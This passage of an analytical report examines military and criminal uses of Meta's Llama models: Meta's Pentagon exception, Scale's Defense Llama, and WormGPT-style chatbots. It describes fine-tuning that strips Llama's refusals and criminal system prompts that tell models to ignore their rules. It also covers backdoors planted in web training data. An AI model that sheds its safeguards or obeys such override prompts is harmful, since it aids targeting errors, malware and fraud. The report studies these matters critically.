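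Meta granted the exception without removing the ban from its acceptable use policy. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes*, a New York Times story, correctly describes the move as an exception. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, released five months after Clegg's announcement, repeats the ban on military use and espionage and adds references to American laws on biological and chemical weapons to that clause. Neither the Llama 3 nor the Llama 4 policy mentions the exception, so somebody who read only the policy would conclude that the Pentagon may not use Llama.

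AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024) says the decision appears to contravene Meta's own policy. The decision did conflict with the policy's wording, but a company can waive terms it wrote for its own product, so contractors with Meta's approval weren't breaking the license.

Neither Clegg nor Kaplan sets out the terms of Meta's exception, such as whether it covers contractors they didn't name or whether any military uses remain off limits. The policy also bans activities subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military goods. Even if Meta waives this condition, contractors must still follow the regulations.

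### Whether the ChatBIT report prompted the move

No available source shows that Meta was responding to embarrassing news, although the timing made it look that way. There is good evidence that the work had begun much earlier.

Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells AI tools to the military, announced Defense Llama on the same day as Clegg's post. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reports that Scale had configured and fine-tuned it from Llama 3 "over the last year". Meta had released Llama 3 only six and a half months before, so some of that year presumably went into earlier preparation, but the work still took far longer than three days. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) describes the product as a collaboration with Meta and quotes Meta's chief strategy officer, so Meta clearly knew about it. The week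 before Clegg's announcement, Zuckerberg had also told investors that he wanted the public sector to adopt Llama "across the US government".

Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, also argues that Meta could hardly have recruited so many partners in a couple of days, but he thinks the political reaction to ChatBIT was part of Meta's motive. After the Reuters report, Michael McCaul, the chair of the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, called for export controls to keep American AI out of China. Two people with knowledge of the company told the New York Times that Meta's executives already feared harsh regulation of open models and that the report had heightened those fears.

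Reuters's report on ChatBIT may have influenced the date or tone of the announcement, but it probably didn't cause the decision, because Meta had a reason to court the US government anyway.

### What the contractors said they were doing

Most of the uses Clegg named were routine. Oracle was building a tool on Llama that combined information from aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster and more accurately. Amazon and Microsoft hosted Llama on cloud services for sensitive government data, and IBM offered it to national security agencies that run their own data centers.

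Lockheed Martin used Llama to write code, analyze data and improve business processes. It had built the model into LMText Navigator, an in-house tool for processing large amounts of data on the company's own computers (Lockheed Martin, 2024). More than 40,000 of its American employees were already using the tool, which makes this the best-supported case of wide use. Some of them may have used the tool before Lockheed Martin added Llama, or with a different model, so fewer than 40,000 may have used Llama itself.

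Scale's work was much closer to combat. Clegg said Scale was fine-tuning Llama for missions such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Scale gives the example of a planner working out how an enemy might attack an American base and how to prepare for it.

In his 2025 post, Kaplan also describes a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, meant to show how AI, along with virtual and augmented reality, could speed up routine repairs. Meta has announced access for allied countries, but Kaplan gives no example of any of them using Llama.

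| Organization | Announced use | Evidence of actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Aircraft maintenance documents | Clegg described it as under development |
| Lockheed Martin | Code, data analysis, business processes | Lockheed Martin said it had added Llama to a widely used tool |
| Scale AI | Planning operations, finding adversaries' vulnerabilities | A Scale executive told DefenseScoop that some military users had access |
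| US Army | Faster equipment repairs | Kaplan described a pilot project |
| Allied armed forces | None named | None public |

All of this evidence comes from companies with something to sell or promote. None of them reports how often Llama made mistakes or whether it saved anyone time. Some of the missing information may be classified, so its absence doesn't mean the tools failed.

### Defense Llama

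Scale built Defense Llama because ordinary chatbots kept refusing to discuss war. Dan Tadross, who leads the company's government work and is a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that a model might answer an officer's question by recommending a diplomatic solution, even during an exercise. He said an officer would "slam the laptop closed" after getting that reply.

To reduce these refusals, Scale fine-tuned Llama 3 on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policies. Trainers then worked on the model's tone by reviewing its answers and supplying the kind they would have preferred, following the intelligence agencies' existing writing guides.

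Scale did partly what hobbyists and criminals do when they make uncensored versions. It weakened Meta's safety training because that training got in the way of the customer's work. Scale also taught the model rules it considered appropriate for the military, and offered it only through Donovan, its platform for controlled government networks. A similar product built on Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 would also need Meta to waive its later ban on removing safety measures.

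In Scale's demonstration, Tadross put the same questions to Defense Llama and another commercial model. Tadross first asked which munition to use on a hardened structure near a civilian building. Defense Llama gave a long reply that covered factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from civilians, while the other model replied with an apology and a refusal. Tadross then asked what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. Defense Llama listed several, including ballistic missiles, cyberattacks and terrorist groups, and the other model refused again.

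The demonstration shows that the fine-tuning reduced refusals, but it provides little evidence that the answers were good. Scale chose the questions, and public summaries of Iran's tactics are easy to find. A fairer test would have experts grade answers from Defense Llama and from trained officers without knowing who wrote which.

DefenseScoop reports that military and national security officials were experimenting with Defense Llama on several classified networks. Tadross said the users included people from combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as special operations. He declined to name the networks or units. This is reasonable evidence that some officials had access to the model, but it doesn't establish that anyone relied on it to plan a real operation.

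It is also unclear how much the military still uses Llama. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, an undated product page, offers custom models still based on Llama 3. It lists "Target Analysis" as a use, but the description underneath covers how an enemy might attack an American base, so the phrase may be less alarming than it sounds. In May 2026 the Pentagon gave Scale a $500 million contract to help sift data and assist decisions, five times the size of a September 2025 deal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Meta has invested in Scale, but that isn't evidence that this work uses Llama.

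### The airstrike advertisement

Scale's website advertised Defense Llama with an imaginary exchange in which a user asked which JDAMs (bombs fitted with guidance kits) an F-35B fighter could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimizing collateral damage. The chatbot suggested three bombs weighing between 500 and 2,000 pounds.

The Intercept (2024) showed the advertisement to weapons and targeting experts, who thought the answer in it was useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb disposal technician, found factual errors in the answer, such as the recommendation of a 500-pound penetrating bomb, which the United States doesn't have. He also said nobody could give worthwhile advice about a building knowing only that it was made of concrete.

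The experts were just as critical of the question. Ball explained that asking for a JDAM rules out weapons that forces would normally choose to limit civilian harm, so a competent adviser would have challenged the request. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, the director of Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be most dangerous for a user without expertise, who would be less likely to notice the errors or question whether the strike needed a JDAM.

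Scale replied that it would be ridiculous to treat a hypothetical example on a website as the output of the real product, and later added a caption reading "for demo purposes only". It is fair to object to judging Defense Llama by the advertisement, although it is strange for Scale to advertise the product's accuracy with an answer it won't defend. There is still no published evidence for Scale's claim that the model gives accurate responses.

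The advertisement doesn't show that anybody used Llama to choose bombs. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept that no American targeting team was using such a model for that purpose. He can't have known about every unit, and he was speaking in late 2024. Scale didn't answer when asked whether military customers used the product this way, and Meta declined to comment.

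Bryant also said that a team of experts normally works together toward a targeting decision. Tadross expects tools like Defense Llama to reduce the number of people who gather information at headquarters, so that fewer people can decide faster. This would save work, but some of those people may also be catching mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a model gets 5% of facts wrong, and each officer who checks them independently catches 80% of the errors. The share of facts that reach the commander wrong would be 0.2% with two officers checking, 1% with one, and 5% with none. The military would therefore need to test more than the model's accuracy.

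### Meta's case for the exception

Kaplan's most convincing argument is that a government can download Llama, train it on secret data and run it on a classified network or a device in the field, without sending that data to an AI company. This was an advantage in November 2024. On the day Clegg made his announcement, OpenAI revealed its first, limited ChatGPT Enterprise partnership with the Pentagon, which covered only unclassified systems.

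Clegg also argued that national security now depends partly on economic strength and technology. He expected one open AI standard to spread around the world, as the Linux and Android operating systems had, and thought democracies would be better off if it were American rather than Chinese. Zuckerberg was still making a version of this argument in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay, published with the release of Muse Glimmer, criticized American restrictions that he said benefit foreign labs.

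The argument about standards supports publishing Llama more than it supports letting soldiers use it. Software becomes a standard when many developers build on it, and only a small share of them work for armies. The argument also served Meta's commercial interest, since the company wanted as many AI products as possible to be built on Llama. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Meta would have had a reason to make it even if the benefit to allied security were small.

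Clegg and Kaplan both address the danger of misuse by citing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding set of principles that the United States and many allies support. They say governments are responsible for using AI ethically and within international law. According to the Bloomberg story, Meta would have no say in how agencies used Llama.

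This makes some sense, because a democratic government has courts, legislators and military lawyers to oversee its forces, and few people would want Meta to decide how an army fights. But these institutions can correct a problem only if they learn about it, which is difficult when the model runs on a classified network. An officer also can't use the principles to determine whether a particular model is accurate enough for a particular job.

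### The case against commercial models in targeting

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the strongest case against this kind of use, although it appeared shortly before Meta announced the exception. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They argue that the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected how armies already use AI. They are most concerned about its use for intelligence, surveillance and selecting targets.

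This criticism applies to Meta's published tests for Llama 3, which examined whether the model could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, but not whether it could summarize an intelligence report without inventing a fact. An invented fact in such a summary could get someone killed even if everyone involved had permission to use Llama.

Khlaaf and colleagues say that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that Israel's military used in Gaza, relied on faulty personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of the three is a large general-purpose model like Llama, so the systems are evidence of what can go wrong with AI targeting in general. The researchers also cite simulations in which off-the-shelf language models often escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. These simulations are more relevant to Llama, but a model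 that Scale has fine-tuned on military doctrine may behave better or worse than the models tested.

They also argue that large models pose a security risk because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the web, where an attacker can plant material. A model trained on it might behave normally until a certain phrase appears, then give a wrong answer. The military usually requires traceability, a record of where every component came from, so that it can find this sort of tampering. Nobody can trace a language model's answers back through billions of weights to particular web pages. Llama's users can't inspect the training data either because, as Meyer notes, Meta doesn't disclose it.

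Running Llama on a classified network stops secrets from leaking through an AI company's servers, but it wouldn't remove any sabotage already in the weights when the military downloaded them. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against operational use. Her warning carries particular weight because the Navy is a potential customer.

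Their argument about personal data is less convincing for Llama. They worry that models trained on civilians' information could help an army identify and track people, and that enemies could extract the information from the model. This is possible, but an intelligence agency can also buy or collect such data directly, and a database is usually more reliable than a language model's reproduction of a web page. They don't measure how much a model would add to these sources.

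They also go too far in saying that attacks on closed models make the debate about publishing weights futile. One study they cite is titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and part of a model is much less useful than a complete download. But most of their other objections apply to closed models as well as open ones. If they are right, the Pentagon's problem is with commercial language models generally, and replacing Llama with ChatGPT wouldn't fix it.

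The researchers suggest that militaries may have to keep these models out of their systems. They want governments to consider developing separate military models, though they admit these could still be inaccurate and vulnerable to some attacks. These precautions seem excessive for sorting maintenance manuals, where a technician can check the original page, but they are much more reasonable for choosing targets, where checking may be harder and a mistake can't be undone.

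### Permission without a published assessment

Meta appears to have published no assessment of Llama's reliability or potential harm in military use before making the exception. Clegg's and Kaplan's posts don't cite one, and none of Meta's earlier tests covered the work contractors announced. Meta or the Pentagon may have run private tests. The Intercept notes that the Pentagon's AI office had chosen Scale to develop ways of testing language models for military planning, which gave Scale a role in testing the kind of product it sells.

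Approved defense use is therefore outside Meta's assessments, just as the Chinese military projects were. Lifting the ban also doesn't contradict any forecast Meta had made, because the ban was a rule about what people may do with Llama, not a prediction. A company can forbid a use without estimating how likely it is to cause harm.

However, the exception shows a weakness in treating bans as safeguards. Meta had listed military use among activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm. It then allowed some armed forces to plan operations with Llama, without publishing evidence that the risk had fallen. The change makes sense if Meta was only worried about hostile users, since it presumably trusts the US Army more than the PLA. It makes much less sense if Meta was worried that Llama might give bad advice, because Llama could give American officers false information about a bomb too.

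The ban may still have influenced companies that cared about following Meta's terms. Scale and Lockheed Martin both announced their work as collaborations with Meta, while the ChatBIT team published theirs without any sign of Meta's approval. If the ban did influence such companies, it mostly restricted contractors Meta was willing to trust. That would be a reason to grant them an exception, though Clegg didn't mention it.

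A ban like this deserves little weight in estimates of how people will use a model unless the developer also explains who can waive it and on what evidence. Meta cited its policy when Reuters asked about the PLA's use of Llama. Three days later, Meta permitted American contractors to do much the same kind of work, though nothing in the policy's text indicated that it might.

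## Whether Llama's availability made a difference

Some of the people who used Llama could have done much the same with another model. The best evidence for this is what other people used for similar work at about the same time, since a model released in 2025 was no use to a team working in 2023. If a team downloaded Llama in March 2023 and could have got an equally good model elsewhere that September, Llama's release gave it a six-month head start. How much that mattered depends on what the team did in those months.

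### Hacking services without Llama

WormGPT, probably the best-known criminal chatbot of 2023, apparently didn't use Llama. Cybersixgill, a security company, describes a post from 14 July 2023 that advertised the chatbot on a Russian-language forum. When someone asked whether it was based on LLaMA or Alpaca, the seller named GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J dates from 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *WormGPT Might Become Hackers' New Best Imaginary Friend*, so criminals could have used it well before Meta released Llama.

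LLaMA's weights had leaked four months before the forum post, so the seller could have used them. Perhaps work on WormGPT had started before the leak, or GPT-J was good enough. The seller's claim is also the only evidence that the model was GPT-J. Unit 42 writes that WormGPT "reportedly" used GPT-J, and that its creator claimed to have fine-tuned the model on malware.

WormGPT shows that somebody could start a criminal chatbot business without Llama, but not that the product was as good as it would have been with Llama. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never got access, so they couldn't test how well it worked.

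Later sellers reused the WormGPT name for chatbots based on newer models. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two that Cato Networks found on BreachForums, a criminal marketplace. An account named xzin0vich posted one that ran on Mixtral in October 2024, and another named keanu posted one that ran on xAI's Grok in February 2025. Both sellers told the model to ignore its rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software adds to every conversation. Neither seems to have retrained the model.

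Meta had released Llama 3.1 by October 2024, so both sellers chose another model when a recent Llama was free to download. Nytheon's operators mixed models from four developers in one service. This suggests that by late 2024 criminals treated Llama as one of several options.

The attackers behind LAMEHUG, malware reported in July 2025, didn't need Llama either. The Hacker News (2025) identifies the model they used as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model designed for programming. The malware reached it through Hugging Face's online service. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalog of hacking techniques, calls it the first known malware to query hosted language models during an attack. Many models can write the commands the attackers wanted, which were for tasks such as collecting basic information about a computer.

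### What else China's military was using

Chinese military researchers had alternatives to Llama earlier than the coverage of ChatBIT might suggest. According to Haver, DataExa, a Chinese company that supplies the PLA, listed three models in October 2023 on the platform it had used to build its own military model: Llama, BLOOM from the BigScience research project, and ChatGLM from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A video from November 2023 indicates that DataExa used ChatGLM for its intelligence chatbot.

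DataExa therefore could have used Llama but chose a Chinese model for much the same job as ChatBIT's, seven months before the ChatBIT paper came out. This is some of the best evidence that ChatBIT's developers didn't need Llama. But the ChatBIT team may have started work even earlier, because it compared its model with Vicuna, which came out in spring 2023. The quality of DataExa's chatbot is also unknown.

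NORINCO, the arms maker whose researchers proposed using Llama 2 for simulated troops, also had an alternative to Llama. In October 2024, two months after that proposal, an academy in the same group applied for a patent on a model for intelligence work based on ChatGLM. The designers planned to fine-tune it on intercepted signals, reports from human agents, satellite imagery and public sources, then prompt it for each stage of the work, from planning what to collect to evaluating the results. The design is far more ambitious than ChatBIT, though a patent application doesn't show that anybody built it.

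PLA researchers also considered closed American models. In June 2024 the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute applied for a patent on using a language model to turn online news into organized records of political and economic events. Its researchers discussed fine-tuning the model through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo interface.

Still, some PLA researchers continued to choose Llama when they had alternatives. In October 2024, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology filed a patent application for a system to process satellite imagery. The application repeatedly names Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B, which were both over a year old by then. The inventors may have chosen these models only because they knew them well, but that is still an advantage, since switching to another model takes time.

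### The move to DeepSeek

In 2025 the PLA turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. By late May, Haver had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and defense industry purchasing records, the earliest from February. Some are repeated references to the same document, so there were fewer purchases than references. DeepSeek appeared much more often than ChatGLM or Qwen. Among the tenders Reuters saw that year, a dozen indicated DeepSeek models and one referred to Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

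The requests cover a wide range of tasks. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyze flight paths. Another request was for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyberattack practice range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models and included "intelligent attack" among its functions.

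Several Chinese uses of DeepSeek resemble earlier proposals for Llama. In 2024, Chinese police researchers wrote about using Llama to summarize incidents and sort reports. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found police testing DeepSeek for much the same tasks a year later, mostly to draft documents. Cheung and Lau also cite researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who think DeepSeek could help commanders in electronic warfare by combining radar, satellite and drone data. AVIC's Chengdu institute also supports adopting DeepSeek.

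However, a request for a DeepSeek product doesn't show that the product works. Cheung and Lau report that some Chinese defense researchers found DeepSeek's V3 model unstable and too aggressive in assigning targets. They also point out that the PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so a few dozen notices in six months are a tiny fraction. McFaul and Bresnick say that purchasing documents aren't enough to make comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

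The PLA may also prefer DeepSeek for political reasons. McFaul and Bresnick note that many of the documents require domestic technology, which would rule out Llama even if it did the job better. The change shows that the PLA was willing to work without Llama in 2025, but it is very weak evidence about what the PLA could have used in 2023.

### When DeepSeek is also Llama

Some users who appear to have switched away from Llama may still have been using it. The Independent's *China reportedly using DeepSeek AI model to support its military* describes a PLA hospital that approved "R1-70B" to suggest treatment plans and ran it on local servers. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, dates the original newspaper report to 23 March 2025. In May, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen advanced Nvidia chips for research with models it called DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B.

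The full name of the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers from the much larger full R1. The hospital and the laboratory seem very likely to have used this version. If so, they were running a Llama derivative under a Chinese company's name. Meta's ban on military use would also apply to the derivative.

This doesn't show that the PLA depended on Llama, because the laboratory also asked for Qwen-32B, a much smaller alternative. But some mentions of DeepSeek are evidence that Llama was used, so it would be wrong to count them all as proof that China could do without Meta's models. Other products could be misclassified in the same way if their names don't reveal which model their developers started from.

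### Role-play services and propaganda

Llama probably mattered more to the early role-play services. Mistral AI didn't release its first model until September 2023, two months after Llama 2. Gryphe made MythoMax by merging models that other hobbyists had built from Llama 2, so the work depended on a community using the same base model. Without Llama 2, that community would have had to settle on another model, and the alternatives in summer 2023 were worse.

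Role-play services had more models to choose from by 2024. Muah.AI, for example, apparently also offered a Mistral derivative and GPT-4, so it could probably have dropped its Llama model without losing much business.

CopyCop's operators had used another company's AI before Llama 3 existed. If they later switched to Llama, the main benefit was that nobody could cut off their access. Any capable open-weight model would have given them the same benefit. Mistral and Alibaba both offered such models by October 2024, when the Washington Post reported that the operators were using Llama 3.

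| Use of Llama | Date | Alternative used or proposed for similar work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreedomGPT, help with hacking | By October 2023 | WormGPT, reportedly on GPT-J | July 2023 |
| MythoMax, sexual role-play | 2023 | Models based on Mistral's weights | After September 2023 |
| ChatBIT, military intelligence | Published around June 2024 | DataExa's chatbot on ChatGLM | November 2023 |
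| NORINCO's simulated troops | August 2024 | NORINCO's design for an intelligence model on ChatGLM | October 2024 |
| Police research | June and August 2024 | Police trials of DeepSeek | 2025 |
| AVIC's radar jamming | October 2024 | Proposals to use DeepSeek in electronic warfare | 2025 |
| CopyCop's fake news sites | By October 2024 | OpenAI's models, very likely | Spring 2024 |

The table gives the strongest evidence that other models could have replaced Llama in hacking, military intelligence and propaganda, because people were already doing similar work with other models before or around the time they used Llama. The DeepSeek examples for policing and radar jamming came after the Llama ones. Chinese researchers could probably have used ChatGLM for both in 2024, since their colleagues were using it for other military work, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

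Llama probably made the most difference in 2023, when it was much better than most other models people could download. By the end of 2024, its contribution was probably small in all of these fields. WhiteRabbitNeo's makers had switched to Qwen by then because they thought it was a more capable base model.

### Rivals that owe something to Llama

The argument about substitutes holds only if the substitutes would have existed without LLaMA. This is true of GPT-J and BLOOM, which are older than LLaMA, but it is less certain for later models. Two of Mistral AI's three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on the first LLaMA at Meta. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the design of their first language model largely followed LLaMA's, and many other developers also copied LLaMA's design.

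But this influence came mostly from Meta's research rather than the release of its weights. Meta described LLaMA's design in a paper, which another company could have followed even if Meta had never released the weights. A company can also hire Meta's researchers regardless of what Meta publishes. DeepSeek, however, needed Llama's weights to make its 70-billion-parameter R1.

Meta may also have put pressure on competitors to publish their own models, since developers had less reason to pay for a mediocre closed model once they could download Llama for free. Good evidence for how much this influenced Chinese companies is hard to find, and they had their own reasons to publish. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that wide adoption of China's open models leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. She reports that Qwen had over 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, more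 than any other model family. By August, Chinese companies seemed to be putting pressure on Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open weights as a way to challenge the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot.

McFaul and Bresnick mention another route: Chinese companies reportedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. A company can do this with a closed model as long as it can send questions and save the answers, so keeping Llama closed would not have prevented it.

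Whether Llama made a difference also depends on what we assume Meta's competitors would do. Suppose a criminal can choose among five equally good open models. If one developer withdraws its model, the criminal can use another, but if all five do, the criminal has no comparable open model left. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model made no difference, even though the five together made a large one. The evidence on substitutes is therefore a reasonable defense of Meta's own decision in 2024 or 2025, but a poor defense of the industry's practice of publishing weights.

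### What investigators cannot see

Misuse of open weights is harder to detect than misuse of a hosted service. Simonovich told The Record that xAI could in theory recognize the system prompts of criminal chatbots built on Grok and cancel their access, though he expected a "cat-and-mouse game". Nobody can do this to a seller who runs Mixtral or Llama on a private server.

Most of the known Llama cases came to light because somebody published or advertised what they were doing, or made a mistake. ChatBIT's developers wrote a paper, and FreedomGPT's sellers posted on a hacking forum. CopyCop's operators left the model's notes in their articles, and role-play services left their servers exposed, where UpGuard found them. Somebody who did the same things without publicity or mistakes would probably not appear in any of this research.

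The known cases are therefore a minimum, and it's impossible to say what share of misuse they represent. There's also no reliable count of Llama users. Ten known criminal services would suggest a serious problem among a hundred commercial users, but a very small one among a million.

The scan by SentinelOne and Censys came closer to a proper sample because the researchers looked for computers running open models, whatever people used them for. But it covered only machines that used Ollama and that anyone could reach over the internet. Careful criminals and careful hospitals would both hide their machines, so the scan could make harmful use look more or less common than it is. In Aaj TV's copy of the Reuters story, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne compared the situation to an iceberg.

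Some known services also keep their models secret. Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, which its sellers began advertising around September 2025 for $50 a month. WormGPT 4 wrote a working script to encrypt every PDF file on a Windows computer. Its developers won't say whether they fine-tuned a model or just jailbroke one. The developer of KawaiiGPT, a free rival, claims to have built a custom model, which Unit 42 didn't confirm. Either service could run on Llama, so neither can be counted as a criminal service that managed without it.

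Purchasing records have a different bias. They make the PLA look more dependent on DeepSeek, and less on Llama, than it is, because a PLA unit publishes a tender when it buys a DeepSeek product, but a researcher can download Llama for free without one. The Chinese military also publishes a great many papers, patents and tenders. Another country's army could use Llama just as much and leave far less public evidence.

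### What Meta said it would monitor

Meta's public commitments to follow up on its models are mostly general. Its Frontier AI Framework describes a process for "monitoring and managing risk throughout" the development and release of its most advanced models. That process can't cover copies of Llama that people run on their own computers.

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a stricter one, which it announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a preparedness report for each advanced model it releases, whether open or closed. The report must explain the risks Meta assessed, its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Meta will update the report promptly if something changes the assessment, for example if the model is "involved in a major incident" or goes from a closed release to an open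 one. Meta also says it has a program for identifying incidents from internal and external sources.

If Meta follows this, its predictions will be easier to judge, because outsiders will be able to compare what it expected of a model with what it wrote after something went wrong. Meta also says it normally tests a version without safety measures first, which addresses one weakness of its Llama tests. When it estimates the remaining risk, it will consider reported incidents involving other relevant models, which could include Llama.

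Like the earlier framework, though, this one is about catastrophes, so a chatbot for military analysts or a network of fake local newspapers probably wouldn't count as a major incident. Meta's promises also concern its newest models and don't commit the company to investigating how people used older ones.

Meta doesn't appear to have published a review of how people misused Llama. It mentioned no such review when reporters asked about ChatBIT and the Chinese monitoring tool, and instead cited its use policy and China's spending on AI. In January 2026 Reuters asked how people might report concerns about misuse of open models, and a spokesperson declined to answer, although Meta's Llama policy gives an e-mail address for that purpose. Meta's reports on covert influence networks come closest to a review, but they cover activity on its own platforms.

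Meta could do such a review without seeing private conversations. It could collect the published cases, say which ones its license prohibited, and compare them with its tests of the Llama version involved. It could also report how many complaints it received through that address and what it did about them. The numbers would still be minimums, but outsiders would learn whether Meta had changed anything in response.

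### Chemical and biological weapons

None of the Llama cases that these journalists, companies and researchers described involved an attempt to make a chemical or biological weapon. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Haver studied military intelligence, Lin and colleagues studied hacking and uncensored chatbots, and Recorded Future studied propaganda, so they had little chance of finding such an attempt.

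Even if a thorough search found no cases, that would be weak evidence that none exist. People who attempt this have strong reasons to hide it, and no company can see how someone uses a copy of Llama offline. Police who found the model on a seized computer might keep that secret for years.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a lack of public reports can prove. Suppose ten groups have asked an uncensored Llama for help with a biological weapon, and each had a 5% chance of being publicly discovered. The chance that all ten stayed hidden is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so we would probably have heard nothing. If each had a 50% chance of being discovered, all ten would stay hidden only about once in a thousand times, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence that ten groups had not tried. Nobody knows which chance of discovery is closer to the truth.

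The lack of reported attacks is even weaker evidence about uplift. Very few people want to make such weapons, and most of them would fail for reasons other than a lack of information, such as a lack of materials or laboratory skill. A model could therefore give substantial help to the few who tried without any attack occurring in three years. There could also have been no attacks because people asked Llama for this kind of help many times and got nothing useful.

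The question will matter more for Meta's newer models. Meta judged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that Muse Spark's chemical and biological capabilities likely reached its "high risk" category before it added safeguards. It then released the model with those safeguards as a hosted service. In August 2026 Meta said it would also publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). People have repeatedly removed the refusals from Llama, so Meta would need to show either that this version is less capable or that its safeguards can't be removed in the same way.
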